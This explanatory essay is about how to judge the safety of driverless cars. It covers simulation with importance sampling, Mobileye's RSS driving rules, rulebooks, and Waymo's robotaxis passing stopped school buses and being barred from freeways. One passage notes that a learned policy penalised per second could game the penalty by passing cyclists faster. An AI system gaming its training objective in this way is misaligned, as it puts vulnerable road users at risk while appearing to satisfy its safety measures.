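A simulator can drive many more miles than a fleet, but if it reproduces ordinary traffic, nearly all of those miles are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects the result for their higher frequency.

Suppose that the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, and that the driverless car hits it in 2% of those. An engineer who simulated 10,000 ordinary encounters would see about one hard stop and probably no crash. The engineer instead makes the car ahead brake hard in one run out of ten. In 10,000 runs there are now about 1,000 hard stops and 20 crashes. Each hard stop was 1,000 times more likely than on the road, so each crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash:

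20 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 2 × 10^-6 crashes per encounter

This equals the true rate, 1/10,000 × 2%. Ordinary simulation would need 500,000 runs to produce a single crash on average.

The correction is right on average only if every event that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the simulation. If the simulation leaves out lorries shedding their loads, for example, the estimate omits those crashes. If it includes such events but makes them rarer than on the road, a single crash of that kind counts as more than one and can distort the total.

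Traffic is harder to simulate than a single braking car because many road users make a new decision every moment. An engineer who makes all of them more aggressive all the time has to multiply hundreds of corrections together. A few runs then get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., *Nature*, 2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and attempt a dangerous manoeuvre only when it was likely to be informative.

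Rare events also made training difficult, because a learner gets little useful data from hours of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic, which at the upper end would reduce 30 million hours of testing to 300.

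Several of the same researchers have since tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps of the University of Michigan's test facility (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). They estimated 3.01 × 10^-3 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault that could leave the car stuck in a small roundabout, but only when an entering vehicle strayed slightly towards the car's path at a particular position relative to the car. The developers have since fixed the fault.

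The result is little evidence of how well the method works for a good driving system. At 3 × 10^-3 per mile, Autoware would crash about once in 330 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, so the engineers could have estimated its rate without importance sampling. Estimating a rate as low as a human driver's, or the much lower rate of fatal crashes, is a harder test.

A simulated crash rate also depends on how well the simulator represents the road and the car. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects, so its crash rate leaves out crashes caused by objects its cameras or lidar would have missed. The invented System B, which stops for every pedestrian it detects but occasionally misses one, would look nearly perfect in such a test.

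To check the simulated traffic, Liu and colleagues compared crashes between its human drivers with Michigan's crash records. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles and the recorded rate was 3.00, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that simulated people crash with one another about as often as real people do. It doesn't show how people would react to a driverless car that stops in a roundabout for no visible reason. The test also covered only daytime driving in good weather on roads with a 30 mph limit. Even if a simulator reproduces the frequency of crashes, estimating deaths requires a separate, reliable model of injuries.

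### Evidence for a rule about single events

One clear recording of a breach is enough to show that a car has broken a per-event rule such as "never run a red light", but no number of correct stops can prove that it will always comply, because it may fail at the next light.

Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a pass-fail test of 14 driving skills, such as following another car or turning left across traffic. They ran each test case three times, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once. It passed six skills. It failed the left turn, with 7 collisions in 273 runs.

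The passes are much weaker evidence. Autoware avoided a collision in all 108 runs in which another car cut in. By the same rule of three, this gives 95% confidence only that its crash rate in such runs is below 3/108, or 2.8%. That bound also assumes that the runs are independent, and three repeats of the same case are not. On the physical test track, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, which is compatible with a 26% chance of failure in each case. Liu and colleagues present the Tesla test only to demonstrate that the procedure works on a real car.

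An assessor who wants to rely on passes therefore has to turn the rule into a claim about a rate. For example, a million red lights without a violation would support a claim of fewer than 3 violations per million. This takes far less driving than supporting a claim about deaths, because cars encounter red lights so often.

An engineer who only wants to refute the rule can search for a failure directly. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to a collision. It does not estimate a crash rate, and the number of failures it finds depends on where and how long it searches. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reported that many of the collisions it found were useless to engineers. In one typical case, the car slowed down and a pedestrian walked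 into its side. When they changed the search to look for collisions in which the car had broken a set of driving rules, it found cases such as a car failing to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise. They first had to define a proper response, because a collision alone could not show that the car had done something wrong.

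## Mobileye's driving rules and the meaning of a blameless crash

Corso and colleagues took their definition of a proper response from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes car cameras and driving software. RSS is probably the best case anyone has made for judging a driverless car one event at a time. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turned it into formulas that a computer can check.

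Under Mobileye's rules, a car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must be careful where it cannot see far. It must not insist on its right of way, so a car with a green light still has to brake for one stuck in the intersection. It must also avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

When Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, announced the RSS rules, it claimed only that the car would not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". It did not promise zero crashes because, unless a car stays parked, it can be surrounded by traffic and unable to stop another car from swerving into it.

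### Why Mobileye rejected counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it naive to try to prove safety by accumulating miles. They assume that human driving causes 10^-6 deaths per hour and that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Verifying a rate of 10^-9 deaths per hour would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the developer would have to repeat those miles after any change to the planning software.

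The amount of driving needed depends on the target. RAND's figure for human drivers is about 3.3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour at 30 miles per hour, a third of the rate Mobileye assumed. Checking the EU's indicative target of 10^-7 per hour would take a hundredth of the driving needed to check 10^-9.

Mobileye's objection to simulation is harder to answer. A simulator might predict the crash rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. If the engineers then change the policy, once in 100 million hours the new one might do something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator can miss that crash, despite being accurate for the old policy, because nobody had a reason to model how people react to the odd behaviour. The problem is presumably worse for a learned policy, because each round of training can introduce behaviour that no engineer chose.

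Developers also count disengagements, in which a test driver takes over to prevent a crash. Disengagements are easier to count than crashes because they are more common, but a company can keep the number low by testing on empty roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near-crashes predict the rare, difficult cases. They think a fixed list of test scenarios has a similar weakness, because developers may tune the car to pass them.

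Their last reason is that a crash rate does not explain why a particular crash killed someone. With a rule, an investigator can calculate from a recording whether the car left enough room. Before the car is ever driven, engineers can also prove that its planning software follows the rule.

### The safe following distance

The rule about not hitting someone from behind requires a minimum gap:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

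If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the time the rear car needs to respond
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b, the least the rear car will brake afterwards
- B, the most the front car will brake

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it is assumed to, just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s²,

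d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, especially to how hard the car itself will brake.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Lead braking 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 48.2 m |
| Lead braking 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| Own braking 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 76.7 m |
| Own braking 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
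| Response time 0.1 s instead of 1 s | 28.0 m |

A car takes 2.8 seconds to cover a gap of 56.5 metres. If every car were 5 metres long and kept that gap, a lane would carry about 1,170 cars an hour, compared with 1,600 if they all drove two seconds apart. Assuming the car ahead could stop instantly would raise the gap to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and traffic flow, and want regulators to set the values, including different ones for wet or icy roads.

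IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model has to include for a set of common driving situations, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but doesn't set their values. In this example, two developers could both follow the standard, with one assuming that the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the other assuming 10 m/s², and their gaps would differ by 13 metres.

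When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what RSS terms a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* for *ρ* seconds, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The EU's cut-in formula also combines a response time with a braking distance, but it determines when a vehicle must avoid a collision, whereas the RSS formula determines when a vehicle must start to respond.

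### What the proof covers

The proof that a car following the rules never hits the car ahead works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and there is no collision if the gap never becomes unsafe. If the gap does become unsafe, it is at that moment just long enough for the proper response to work, so the car either gets back to a safe distance or stops in time. The same argument then applies to the next unsafe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of the proof for movement along a lane in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

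Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. They treat each pair of road users separately, and a car near several road users obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. If all road users followed the rules and every assumption held, there would be no collisions.

Real road users don't all follow the rules, so the proof gives no overall crash rate. In one of the paper's examples, a car follows another on a highway at 30 m/s. The car ahead swerves at the last moment, revealing a stopped vehicle. Even braking at 10 m/s², the following car needs 45 metres to stop. If it has 30 metres left and no room to swerve, it hits the stopped vehicle at about 62 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. RSS can allow such a short gap if the car responds quickly and brakes as well as the one in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision,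 and the car that crashed was entitled to assume that the driver ahead had kept a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it may be unclear who is responsible.

Under the rules, a pedestrian can also be at fault. If someone steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible, and it had no duty to slow down beforehand. The car may also assume that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump into the road. Without some assumption of this kind, it would have to crawl past every parked van. But if a child does run out from behind a van and is hit, a budget for injuries would count that collision like any other.

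Whether a crash counts as blameless can depend on small details of the arithmetic. For a pedestrian running along a residential road at 10 km/h, the paper says a car should not enter their path less than about 15 metres ahead. If the car enters farther ahead and the pedestrian runs into it, the pedestrian is responsible. But the paper's own values for reaction time, acceleration and braking give a distance of about 5 metres, and a regulator who adopted that figure would excuse many more collisions.

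The rule for following cars also depends little on whether the front car had a reason to brake. With the values above, the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s² for a plastic bag, and a driver who hits it from behind is responsible for not leaving enough room. Two fleets could drive the same distance, one with 40 crashes, all blameless, and the other with 15 crashes, 5 of them its fault. The first fleet would rank better under RSS, and the second would rank better under a limit on crashes.

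The duty to avoid crashes that others cause reduces this difference. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must assume that driver will carry on as before and look for an evasive manoeuvre that does not break its obligations to anyone else. RSS does not require a car to scrape a neighbouring car to avoid hitting a pedestrian, although most people would surely prefer the scrape.

### A rate for sensing errors

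The proof assumes that the car knows where everything is, but a real car may fail to detect a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore limit at-fault accidents caused by sensing mistakes, software bugs or hardware failures to 10^-9 per hour. At that rate, an American who drives 300 hours a year would have one such accident every 3.3 million years on average. The paper cites aviation as a precedent, but the airliner limit of 10^-9 applies to each failure condition separately, while Mobileye's covers all these causes together.

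Mobileye distinguishes two kinds of sensing error. A miss is a dangerous situation that the system takes to be safe, and a ghost is a safe situation that it takes to be dangerous. Ghosts matter because they may make the car brake hard at speed with another car close behind.

To reach the target, Mobileye proposed three separate sensing systems that vote. An error affects the car only if at least two of them make it. If each system has a probability p of a miss in an hour, and the same for a ghost, the probability of either error after the vote is at most

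6cp²

The 6 comes from multiplying three pairs of systems by two kinds of error. The factor c is 1 if the systems fail independently and higher if they tend to fail together. With c = 1, a total of 10^-9 requires a p of about 1.3 × 10^-5, or one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. By the rule of three, a developer could show this with about 230,000 hours of error-free recordings for each system, instead of 3 billion hours for the whole car. The developer can also replay the same recordings after each update to the sensing software.

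The weak point is c. If errors coincided 100 times more often than chance would predict, the total would be 10^-7. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but has trouble with metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. In fog, a camera tends to miss things and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, tends to report things that aren't there. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer shared errors, but they don't establish how often such errors occur. Butler and Finelli's objection to running several programs in parallel also applies here, since confirming that joint errors are rare enough would take an enormous amount of driving.

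Mobileye has since given crash frequency more weight. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes the mean time between failures as a key benchmark so far, and as easy to understand and measure. aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises two principles in Mobileye's newer design. The mean time between failures must be at least as good as human drivers', and the system must not take unreasonable risks, with Mobileye disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable.

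Matching human drivers is a much easier target than 10^-9. It would be 1,000 times less strict if the failures were fatal crashes and humans had the rate of 10^-6 that Mobileye assumed in 2017. Rules still matter under the second principle, because a car with a good average safety record could fail by taking one unreasonable risk.

### When rules conflict

RSS avoids contradictions among its own rules, but those rules can conflict with traffic law. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without another collision, even if that means crossing a line it normally may not cross.

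Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, extend this ranking to many rules. Each rule gives a sequence of events a score, which is zero if the car complied and higher for worse violations. The engineer then ranks the rules, for example by putting the safety of people above the rules of the road. When every option breaks a rule, the car chooses the one that does best on the most important rule and uses the less important rules to break ties, so a car that ranks people's safety first would accept the scrape to save the pedestrian.

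The alternative is to give each rule a weight and add up the penalties. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, call this tedious and sometimes impossible. Enough small violations can outweigh a serious one, and adding a rule may mean adjusting the weights of the others. They studied merging where a lane ends and drivers from the two lanes are supposed to take turns. In dense traffic, a car that takes its turn may have to enter a gap too short for the safe-distance rule, so they set up one version of the planner that ranks taking turns above safe distance and another that reverses the order.

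The planner simulates many possible futures for each manoeuvre. Under a strict ranking with collision avoidance first, a single simulated collision could rule out a manoeuvre that was better in every other way. Each rule therefore has a threshold. If two manoeuvres both meet the collision threshold, the planner treats them as equal on that rule and moves on to the next.

Like a hazard-rate budget, a collision threshold gives the planner no reason to reduce risk further once it is below the limit. With a threshold of one collision in 1,000 simulated futures, for example, risks of 1 in 10,000 and 9 in 10,000 would both be acceptable, and the planner might choose the second to keep a better distance or a smoother ride.

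### One breach or a hundred

Following too closely for ten minutes could be one violation or thousands, depending on how the engineer counts. Esterle and colleagues encountered this problem because they wrote traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The statement "the car always keeps a safe distance" becomes false at the first breach and stays false for the rest of the trip. If the planner applies a penalty only when the statement becomes false, the car can keep following too closely without further penalty.

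Esterle and colleagues reset the rule after each breach so that a further breach brings another penalty. This works well for separate acts, such as overtaking twice on the wrong side. For a breach that continues, the total penalty depends on how often the planner checks. A car that follows too closely for 4 seconds receives 20 penalties if the planner checks every 0.2 seconds and 40 if it checks every 0.1 seconds. They leave this problem to future work. Multiplying each penalty by the time between checks would solve it for continuing breaches, but would be wrong for a single act such as running a red light.

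The choice of penalty also affects what a car learns. If the car is penalised for each second it spends passing a cyclist too closely, it can reduce the penalty by passing faster, which makes the manoeuvre more dangerous. A single penalty for each pass removes that incentive but treats half a second beside the cyclist the same as half a minute.

Corso and colleagues measured the share of time steps in which the car behaved improperly, and could treat the car as at fault only if that share exceeded a chosen level. In most of the collisions they found with the RSS rules, the car behaved improperly for more than 25% of the simulation. In another simulation, the car responded properly throughout and still hit a pedestrian. However, the share depends on when the recording starts. The same two seconds of improper driving before a crash are 40% of a 5-second recording and 10% of a 20-second one.

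### Training a perception system on rule violations

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues kept the RSS rules separate from the car's learned software. The software may learn which manoeuvre gives the best ride, but the rules limit the steering and acceleration commands it can issue, so it cannot break the rules to gain more reward. Some training methods similarly apply a limit at every step, while others score violations and train the software to reduce that score.

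In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Fan, Lane and colleagues used such a score to train the part of the car that detects objects. Detectors normally learn to make as few mistakes as possible, regardless of how harmful each one is. But missing a parked car directly ahead can cause a crash, while missing one on the far side of the road may do no harm.

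They connected an existing image-recognition model to a simple controller for speed and braking, and ran both in the driving simulator CARLA. Four rules scored the result:

- Collision: the square of the car's speed at every time step in which it is touching an object ahead
- Clearance: the number of metres by which the car is too close, using the RSS formula with a response time of zero
- Unnecessary braking: how hard the car brakes when the road ahead is clear
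- Progress: how far the car's acceleration falls short of what the road allows

Setting the response time to zero makes the clearance rule lenient. In the example at 20 m/s, it reduces the required gap from 56.5 to 25 metres.

The controller keeps all four scores at zero if it knows the true positions of objects and nothing new enters the lane, so most violations should come from detection errors. When a wrong detection led to a violation, training replaced it with the correct answer and gave the correction more weight if the violation was worse. Training took 20 rounds of five 10-second runs, or about 17 minutes of simulated driving.

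Fan and colleagues compared three versions of the model, one trained to improve detection accuracy, one to reduce rule violations and one to do both. They trained the versions only in clear weather, then tested them on a new map in clear weather and in fog. Lower scores are better.

| Trained for | Collision score, clear | Total score, clear | Collision score, fog | Total score, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
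| Detection accuracy | 42.8 | 105.6 | 303.6 | 479.3 |
| Rule violations | 25.1 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 129.4 |
| Both | 45.7 | 102.3 | 86.1 | 164.0 |

Training on violations alone reduced the total by 28% in clear weather and 73% in fog. The combined version did nearly as well in fog, but in clear weather it hardly improved on the accuracy-trained model and had a slightly worse collision score.

The large difference in fog is encouraging, but the scores cannot be converted into a crash rate. Fan and colleagues do not report how many test runs ended in a collision. The way they add up violations also makes the collision score hard to interpret. A car that hits something at 10 m/s and stops within one time step scores 100. One that hits it at 5 m/s and pushes it along at that speed for one second (ten time steps) scores 250, although the 10 m/s impact had four times the energy.

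The study takes its rules from the rulebook approach but drops the ranking and adds the four scores. A car that is 40 metres too close for three time steps (0.3 seconds) scores 120 on clearance, more than the car that crashed at 10 m/s. The crash scores lower because one rule is measured in metres and the other in squared speed, not because anyone judged it less serious.

The model also became better at detecting the objects the rules covered, mainly vehicles and people ahead in the same lane. In clear weather, it detected 84% of these objects correctly, compared with 54% for the model trained on accuracy. It was less accurate on all other objects, at 58% compared with 66%. These would include a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, whom the car needs to notice before they step into its lane.

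## Robotaxis that pass stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This per-event rule is easy to apply because an investigator needs only a recording, not a formula for a safe gap or an opinion about who caused a crash. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule, while the company's rate of injury crashes stayed far below that of human drivers.

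### Violations in Atlanta and Austin

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In one, on 22 September, a robotaxi came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's signals from that angle and kept a safe distance from the children, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

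The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October based on this one event. The agency concluded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses, and by late November it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo's robotaxis since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter in which the district said that one robotaxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

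### The recall of December 2025

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused cars to pass stopped school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the road.

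In effect, the software gave not blocking the bus priority over waiting for it. Waymo's fix reversed the order. The wrong order need not have been deliberate. It had done no harm with the old predictions, so testing the order or the new predictions separately might not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It owns all of these vehicles and had already updated them, so no further repairs were needed. The recall mainly created a record of what had gone wrong and what Waymo had done about it, which NHTSA could then check.

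The software fault does not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had issued more than 12, and Atlanta's first case came three months before the August release. The November update also improved how the cars behave around school buses in other ways, presumably because Waymo knew of other causes.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this area (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, Waymo got its 20th citation in Austin. The district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands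 investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 incidents by 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation that day. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall or fine anyone.

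NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one event in which a Waymo stopped for a school bus before passing it. On the morning of 12 January, the bus was picking up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it did the same.

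Five human-driven vehicles and a Waymo passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The Waymo still broke the law, although it had driven better than the others until it received the wrong answer.

NHTSA would count this event, though an engineer who evaluated only the driving software might not, since the car had stopped correctly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which set out the agency's questions to Waymo, defines the system as everything that contributes to automated driving, "on or off the vehicle". This is the right definition because the children at the bus stop are in the same danger whether the software or a remote assistant in Michigan makes the mistake.

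Human assistants also make mistakes. If a fleet sent them 1,000 such questions a week and they wrongly cleared the car to proceed in 1 of 500 cases, those mistakes alone would cause two violations a week, more than Austin was recording. A second assistant could catch some of the mistakes, but both might misread the same unclear image. Letting assistants tell a car to stay stopped, but not to pass a suspected school bus, would remove most of the risk, though some waits would be longer.

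### The recall query of November 2026

The NTSB added a violation that occurred in Austin on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

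NHTSA's reason was that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

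The public counts suggest the opposite. All six Atlanta cases came before the fix was complete, and Austin had issued nearly all of its first 20 citations by the end of November. Either many more violations occurred after January, or NHTSA is counting events that led to no citation, perhaps from Waymo's own records.

Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, the incident rate could still have fallen sharply. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents, with 40 in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the fix, and 60 in the next 25 school weeks. The weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 2.4. Over the same period, Waymo's driving roughly doubled, from 2 million miles a week to nearly 4 million. Incidents per million miles would therefore have fallen by more than 70%, from 2.2 to about 0.6.

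That would be a good result for a hazard rate, but a recall is supposed to correct the defect, and 60 further violations would be hard to reconcile with that. The violations might also have other causes. If wrong answers by remote assistants caused most of them, for example, Waymo could have corrected the fault it described and still have a fleet that passes stopped school buses. NHTSA says it will determine the causes and whether the fix was adequate.

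### What counts as an encounter

Waymo's defence is that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the violations led to a collision, and that it has received no citations since March 2026. The first of these claims is about exposure, and it could turn a list of violations into a rate:

violations per encounter = illegal passes / times a car met a stopped bus and had to wait

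The denominator should leave out buses that are moving in traffic and those on the far side of a divided road where the law lets cars continue. It must also cover the same place and period as the numerator. If Waymo's cars had 4,000 such encounters a week nationwide, 300 of them in Austin, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be 1 in 200 encounters. Dividing by the national figure would give about 1 in 2,700, which would be wrong because the numerator would leave out violations outside Austin.

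Violations elsewhere are harder to count because not every district has cameras on its buses. Waymo's own records could supply some of the missing data. Through its own monitoring, the company found the 22 September event that it identified as the first caused by the software fault, and that event led to no citation. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the denominator needed to calculate a violation rate.

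Even a correct count gives every encounter equal weight. When a car waits two minutes while children board, its software has many more chances to misjudge the car as being in the way than when the car arrives as the stop arm folds away. Violations per minute of waiting might be more informative for a fault like the one in the August release.

Checking the claim that robotaxis pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do also requires knowing how many times human drivers encounter a stopped bus. Bus cameras can count the drivers who pass illegally, but someone would also have to count those who stop. Waymo's Safety Board considered human passing rates before the recall, but the recall report does not give them.

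Waymo's claim about citations is easier to test. At the earlier Austin rate of 1.5 a week, Waymo would have received around 30 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks from late March to early November. The district's count rose by three in about six school weeks between 1 December and 23 January, a slower rate that would still have produced about ten. Receiving none would be extremely unlikely at either rate, so unless Austin changed how it issues citations, Waymo's violation rate has probably fallen a great deal. But a citation requires a working camera and an official who reviews the video, so having no citations is weaker evidence than a full count from Waymo's records would be.

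Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September incident in Atlanta an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The car approached that bus in an unusual way, but school buses stop many times every school morning, and any city driver has to deal with them.

### Why a low crash rate does not prevent a recall

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. The EU, by contrast, requires approval before sale. Under the federal Vehicle Safety Act, a defect can be in how a vehicle performs, and it is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries, even if nobody has been hurt.

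The law also treats each fault separately. A manufacturer has to fix steering that can lock even if the car model has the lowest death rate on the market. In 1975, a federal appeals court considered how many failures make a defect in a case about General Motors truck wheels that broke. It required a significant number, meaning more than a trivial one, and held that this number depends partly on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. Exposure is therefore relevant, but the court was concerned with the failure rate of the wheels rather than the crash rate of the whole truck.

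Waymo wrote in its filing that driving past a stopped school bus may increase the risk of a collision "relative to remaining stationary". The comparison that matters is therefore with what the car should have done, not with human drivers. By that measure, each illegal pass adds some risk, however safe the car is elsewhere.

A pattern of behaviour is especially strong evidence when thousands of cars run the same software. A human driver may pass a stopped school bus out of impatience, which a ticket may correct, but if software causes one robotaxi to do it, the rest of the fleet may do the same in similar circumstances. NHTSA therefore did not have to wait until enough children had been hurt to estimate an injury rate.

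NHTSA can demand records, and failing to answer its letter could have cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a defective vehicle, NHTSA can order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court. Local fines are much weaker. Austin's tickets were $300 each, so 20 of them came to $6,000. In a training objective, a penalty that small would not affect the policy's behavior.

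### California's notices and the freeway ban

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, there is no driver for police to ticket. Since July 2026, under a California law passed in 2024, an officer who sees such a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company behind the driving system. The company must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), generally within 72 hours.

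Officers use the notice to report a violation to the DMV, not to impose a fine. The DMV issues the permits that driverless cars need in California and can restrict, suspend or revoke them. One notice may mean little, but several of the same kind could show the DMV a pattern. The system is closer to the British one, which also investigates individual infractions, than to an ordinary traffic ticket. The notices are a weak source of statistics because officers have to see the violation, so the number of notices also depends on where the police are.

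On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. On 5 November, three robotaxis had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another had tried to pass police vehicles deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo says that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly driven into areas where construction workers were present.

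The history resembles the school-bus case. Waymo paused freeway rides in May because of problems in construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that, according to the DMV, the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures. The DMV's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows it has solved the problem. The company's crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

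This kind of danger is slow to show up in a crash rate. If a car enters an active work zone 20 times and has a 1% chance of hitting a worker each time, there is an 82% chance that it never hits one. In that case the overall crash rate would look as good as before, although a 1% chance of hitting a worker is far more than anyone would accept from a human driver who ignored the barriers.

### Low net risk as one constraint among several

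Koopman and Widen argue against judging driverless cars by net risk alone, meaning whether they cause less total harm than the human drivers they replace. They treat low net risk as one of several constraints that a safe system must meet. Others include not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently. Doing better than required on one constraint does not make up for failing another, so preventing a hundred rear-end collisions would not excuse passing one stopped school bus.

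Koopman and Widen take their standard for negligence from the law on human drivers. A court asks whether the driver took the care that a reasonable driver would have taken in the circumstances. If someone with 30 years of clean driving passes a stopped school bus and hits a child, that record is not a defence. Koopman and Widen would apply the same test to a computer driver and hold its manufacturer responsible when the computer falls short. Under this test, a driver must wait for the bus but need not be perfect, because reasonable drivers also have accidents.

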